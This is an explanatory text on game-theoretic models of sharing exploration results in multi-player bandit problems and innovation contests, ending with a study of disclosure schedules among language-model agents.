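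4. Those who passed this check exchange their results.
5. Each of them forwards every result she has just received to the other members.

The decision in step 1 depends on who else will stay. Players first check whether every member would gain if the whole group continued. If not, they check smaller and smaller groups until they find one whose members would all gain. They work backwards from the last round, and because they have the same information, they all reach the same answer. The number of possible groups grows quickly with m, so Barnea and colleagues also offer a simpler version in which one departure dissolves the group.

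### Why players show their choices first

Suppose Ana and Ben both believe the new dish is good with probability 0.3, and four more evenings follow tonight. As before, a good dish earns 1 per evening on average and a bad one loses 1. The plan is for both to order the new dish tonight and give up on it if both orders fail.

| What Ana does tonight | Results she learns | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
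| Orders the new dish and stays in the group | Hers and Ben's | 0.032 |
| Orders the new dish but plays alone | Hers | −0.16 |
| Orders the old dish and hears nothing | None | 0 |
| Orders the old dish and still hears from Ben | Ben's | 0.24 |

In the first row, she expects to lose 0.4 on her own plate, but there is a 0.108 probability that at least one of them succeeds, an outcome worth 4 to her over the remaining evenings.

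She would prefer the last row. If the players exchanged results first, she could take Ben's result and leave before he found out what she had ordered. When choices come first, she can't do this, and her best remaining option is to explore.

In Heidhues and colleagues' model, it is harder for Ben to keep his results from Ana, because she can infer them from his later orders. Their plan therefore works only if Ben holds an odd belief about why she paused. In Barnea and colleagues' model, Ben can hide his orders too, so he only has to stop sharing.

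The same exchange would also work in the running example, with its discount factor of 0.9 and no last evening. On the fifth evening the pooled belief is 0.201. Ana expects to gain 0.054 by exploring alongside Ben and nothing if he excludes her, so she explores. The players therefore complete all five joint rounds, as they do under the silent plan, but report their results without delay. Free-riding depends on getting results without exploring, and a group can prevent that without withholding results from everyone.

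### Sharing before leaving

Ana might still be tempted to keep her last result to herself. Suppose she ordered the new dish tonight, it was a failure, and she will give up tomorrow unless Ben has succeeded.

If she refuses to show what she ordered, she doesn't learn Ben's result, which is worth about 0.2 to her. If she shows her order but hides her result, she still receives his, because they exchange results at the same time, but he then excludes her from the next round. If she shares, she can still leave tomorrow, or stay if the news is better than she expected. Sharing is therefore never worse than withholding, though it is no better if she is certain to leave, which is why Barnea and colleagues call it weakly optimal.

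She also cannot gain by hiding a failure so that Ben keeps exploring, as she does in the three-stage game, because she would be excluded and never learn the results of his later trials. In larger groups, she might send her result to Ben but not to Carla, so that the two disagree about whether to go on. The forwarding step prevents this because Ben passes the result on to Carla.

The arrangement has the same weakness here as in the three-stage game. If sending a result reduced the sender's payoff by even 0.01, nobody would send one in the last exchange, because they would get nothing in return later. Players would foresee this, so they would have no reason to send results in the exchange before it either, and the same reasoning rules out sharing in every earlier exchange, back to the first round.

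### How well the group does

Barnea and colleagues measure performance by regret, the average total payoff a player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. In the restaurant example, Ana's regret grows by 1 each time she orders the new dish when it is bad, or the old dish when the new one is good.

When the joint plan always gives all members the same arm, each player's regret is no greater than it would be if everyone had to follow the plan to the end. Members of such a group always agree about when to leave, and they leave only if it benefits them. The next table gives bounds for two plans of this kind and two that divide the arms among the players. Δ is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and a given arm's, and Δ_min is the smallest such gap.

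| Joint plan | How it assigns arms | Bound on each player's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | All use the arm with the highest plausible average | Sum of log T/(mΔ) over the inferior arms, plus K |
| Thompson sampling | All use the arm that looks best in a random draw from their current beliefs | √(KT/m) + K |
| Successive elimination | Players divide the arms and drop those that prove worse | K log T/(mΔ_min) |
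| Explore, then exploit | Each player tests one arm, then all use the best | T^(2/3) K^(1/3) / m^(1/3) |

These bounds are averages over the players' prior beliefs, and they leave out constant factors and, in the second and fourth rows, logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of players halves the main term for UCB and successive elimination. Thompson sampling needs four times as many players to halve it, and the last plan needs eight times as many. The extra K in the first two rows does not shrink as players are added, because when all players use the same arm at the same time, each may have to try every arm at least once.

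### The player who does most of the exploring

Plans that divide the arms can put too much of the burden on one person. Barnea and colleagues give an example, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. Ten players would each have a regret of 100 if they played alone. A joint plan picks one of them at random to do most of the exploring. That player's regret is 200 and the others' is about 22 each, so the average falls from 100 to 40.

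Before the draw, all ten players would gladly accept this plan. After it, the unlucky player does better by leaving. The plan then draws another player from the remaining nine, and that player also leaves. The departures continue in this way, before anyone has used an arm, until every player is alone with a regret of 100.

The guarantee for unequal plans is therefore weaker. Each player's regret is at most that of an imaginary player who receives the worst assignment in every round. This bound is still small for the last two plans in the table because the group learns quickly enough to limit even that player's losses.

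### After someone breaks the rules

The rules so far form a Nash equilibrium, but they do not cover what happens once players hold different information. Suppose Ana has left the group and secretly sends Ben a useful result. Carla can't find out, because players can prove what they sent but not that they received nothing. Ben then knows more than Carla and may not want to share the result with her.

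To make the equilibrium subgame perfect, Barnea and colleagues have all players state at the start of each round whether they know of any past breach. If anyone says yes, everyone plays alone from then on. Every breach is known to at least two players, in this case Ana, who sent the message, and Ben, who knows that she should not have. Each expects the other to report it, so neither gains by denying it. A player doesn't gain by reporting a false breach either, since that player then has to play alone too.

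One forbidden message is punished by ending all sharing, even among players who did nothing wrong. The players might all prefer to resume sharing, but each stays silent because they expect the others to.

The mechanism also works only if players can prove their results. If Ana could forge her evidence, she could eat her usual dish, claim to have tried a different one that failed, and still collect Ben's result. Barnea and colleagues leave open the case where results can't be verified.

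People who act only once cannot be motivated by the threat of losing later exchanges. Schemes for them instead rely on a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that has earlier results they have not seen and can use those results to make an uncertain route worth trying. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) shows that such recommendations can fail when some users may have seen the earlier results without the coordinator's knowledge, although other kinds of message sometimes still work.

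### Charging for information

Even a tiny cost of reporting can end an exchange, but Marlats and Ménager (2011) show in *Strategic communication in exponential bandit problems* that the effect of a price on communication depends on what the payment buys. They start from Keller and colleagues' continuous-time model with two players, but neither player sees the other's choices or results unless someone pays c per unit of time. The information is always truthful.

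| What the payment buys | What the players do |
|---|---|
| An exchange, if both pay | They share over a middle range of beliefs, provided the price is low enough |
| A view of the other's choices and results | The same, or one explores while the other pays to watch, and later they swap |
| The chance to show one's own choices and results | Nobody pays, and each explores as if alone |

In the last game, Ana would pay to inform Ben only if this led him to produce information she could use. Keller and colleagues' model has no such encouragement effect. Marlats and Ménager also let players agree on dates for communicating, but players would not keep the agreement on the last date, and so would not keep it on any earlier date. They do not consider strategies that reward a player for having reported earlier.

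In the exchange game, one player never explores while the other only watches, because nobody pays to hear from someone who isn't exploring. But the game has many equilibria, since at any belief neither player will pay if they expect the other not to.

A price reduces free-riding because a partner's results are worth buying only if the partner explores enough. Let k be the share of Ben's effort that goes into the risky arm. By using the risky arm, a player gives up s − gp per unit of time, where s is again the payoff rate of the safe arm and g that of a good risky arm. When players divide their effort between the arms, this is also what the information from full-time exploration is worth to them. Ana therefore pays for Ben's results only if

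k(s − gp) ≥ c.

If exploring costs 0.4 a day and communication costs 0.1, Ben has to explore at least a quarter of the time. When free-riding would push his effort below that level, communication stops. Each player then explores alone, full time, until the single-player cut-off.

Marlats and Ménager find that total exploration rises with the price of information and is greatest when the price is so high that nobody communicates. This increase in exploration is a poor reason to charge for information. In the running example, two players who share nothing make 14 trials instead of seven, but each still has only a 79% chance of discovering that a good arm is good.

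The effect on speed is a better argument for charging for information. When information is free, players in the symmetric equilibrium explore less and less as they approach the cut-off, so if the arm is bad, they never reach it or stop entirely. With any positive price, they stop in finite time. A moderate price can make them learn faster than free communication or no communication would, at least if they don't start out too optimistic.

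Even so, the players' expected payoffs in the 2011 paper fall as the price rises. *Strategic observation with exponential bandits* (Marlats and Menager, 2021) reverses this result with different rules. Observation is again costly, but a player who stops observing can never resume. In some equilibria, both players explore full time at first, without watching each other, and free-ride only after they begin to observe. All of these equilibria give the players higher payoffs than the symmetric equilibrium with free observation, so here the delay in sharing makes up for the cost of observing.

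### Dividing a prize

The organiser of an innovation contest can choose when to announce successes and how to divide the reward. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies such contests when the innovation may be impossible. The organiser needs only one success. Contestants pay for their own work, and nobody sees how hard the others are trying.

Their two-period example shows why the two choices should be made together. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a $100,000 prize for an innovation that is feasible with probability 1/3. In each period, a contestant can pay $6,000 to work on it, and if it is feasible, the work succeeds half of the time. Both work in the first period, and Ana fails.

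Ana fails in 10 out of 12 such contests. In one of those 10, Ben has succeeded. In another, the innovation is feasible but Ben has failed too, and in the other eight the innovation is impossible. The table shows how much prize money Ana can expect from working again if Ben also works again after a failure.

| Are successes public? | Who gets the prize? | Ana's expected prize from working again |
|---|---|---|
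| Yes | The first to succeed | $4,200 if Ben has failed, nothing if he has succeeded |
| No | The first to succeed | $3,750 |
| Yes | All who succeed, in equal shares | $4,200 if Ben has failed, $25,000 if he has succeeded |
| No | All who succeed, in equal shares | $6,250 |

Only the last contest makes it worth $6,000 to continue without knowing of a success. Both contestants then work in both periods, which raises the chance of an innovation from 25% under the first contest to 31%.

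If the winner takes everything, secrecy discourages Ana, because Ben may already have won. With immediate disclosure, she knows that the prize is still available while she works, and she stops once the organiser has what it wants. Halac and colleagues prove that a winner-takes-all contest works best with immediate disclosure. They also prove that if successes are public, no other division of the prize does better than winner-takes-all. In that case, sharing the prize encourages Ana mainly after Ben has succeeded, when the organiser has no use for a second success.

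When successes are kept secret and the prize is shared, Ana keeps working because, as in the restaurant, Ben may already have succeeded without her knowing. If he has, the innovation is feasible and she can still win half of the prize. Unlike in the restaurant, one person's success could leave nothing for the other, so the organiser has to reserve part of the prize for the second contestant.

The general model has N contestants and continuous time. With a prize of w, a cost of c and a success rate of λ, a public winner-takes-all contest continues until the belief falls to c/(λw). For two contestants, a hidden contest with equal shares produces more innovation exactly when

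λw/2 > c.

This means that Ana would keep working for half the prize if she knew that Ben had succeeded. With more contestants, λw/N ≥ c is enough. If λw/2 is below c, the public winner-takes-all contest is best among contests in which the organiser publishes the full record at chosen dates. If neither condition holds, the best contest may start as a public winner-takes-all race and, if nobody has succeeded by a certain date, continue in secret with equal shares.

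A 2016 version of *Contests for Experimentation* finds that, in a broader class of mechanisms, it is best to share the prize and to disclose only after a certain number of successes. *Designing Dynamic Contests* studies contests in which competitors make partial progress, and finds that an organiser can gain there too by withholding news until a certain time has passed.

The organiser of a hidden contest wants successes kept secret, but contestants could announce their own. Halac and colleagues show that they have no reason to do so when λw/N ≥ c. The news would convince the others that the innovation is feasible and make them work harder, which would reduce the successful contestant's expected share of the prize.

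Contestants in a hidden contest may keep working after somebody has succeeded, so more innovation is not always better for society. If the prize equals the full value of the innovation, a public winner-takes-all contest produces the right amount of work. Hiding successes can improve on a public contest when the innovation is worth much more than the organiser can pay, as may be true of a new medicine.

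*Experimenting with contests for experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) found in a laboratory test that private contests did better than public ones however the organiser divided the prize. This fits the theory for shared prizes under some parameters, but not for winner-takes-all contests, where secrecy should make contestants worry that someone else has already won.

### A designer's schedule for language-model agents

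Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested disclosure schedules on AI agents. They had ten copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages, and a designer decided whose past choices each agent could see.

One of the games was a simple bandit problem. The safe arm paid 10. Exploring cost 8 and paid 24, for a net 16. The payoff from exploring was fixed and the same for everyone, but the agents did not know it at the start. A single trial was therefore enough to reveal it, and all agents received a summary that gave the best reward found so far.

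The group in this game did better when agents saw more of each other's choices. Its total discounted payoff rose from 1,823 when agents saw no individual choices to 2,031 when they saw all of them. The maximum, with everyone exploring from the first round, is about 2,053. In a public-goods game, where each agent could keep its money and still profit from the others' contributions, the same change lowered the total from 9,299 to 5,514. Ilami and Heydari attribute the drop to imitation, which spread low contributions through the group.

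They then varied the timing while keeping the total amount of information fixed. Under a constant schedule, agents saw the same number of others' choices throughout. Under a front-loaded schedule they saw more of them early, and under a back-loaded one they saw more late. In the bandit game with the larger of two information budgets, front-loading raised the payoff by 16 points, or less than 1%, over the constant schedule.

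Ilami and Heydari compared front-loading with back-loading in all six games at both budgets. No difference remained significant after correcting for the likelihood of false positives across 12 comparisons. Timing may still matter, because each schedule had only 12 runs per game and budget, and the bandit game left little room for improvement. The designer set the schedule and the agents did not choose when to disclose anything, so the experiment does not test whether language-model agents would hold back a result to keep others exploring.
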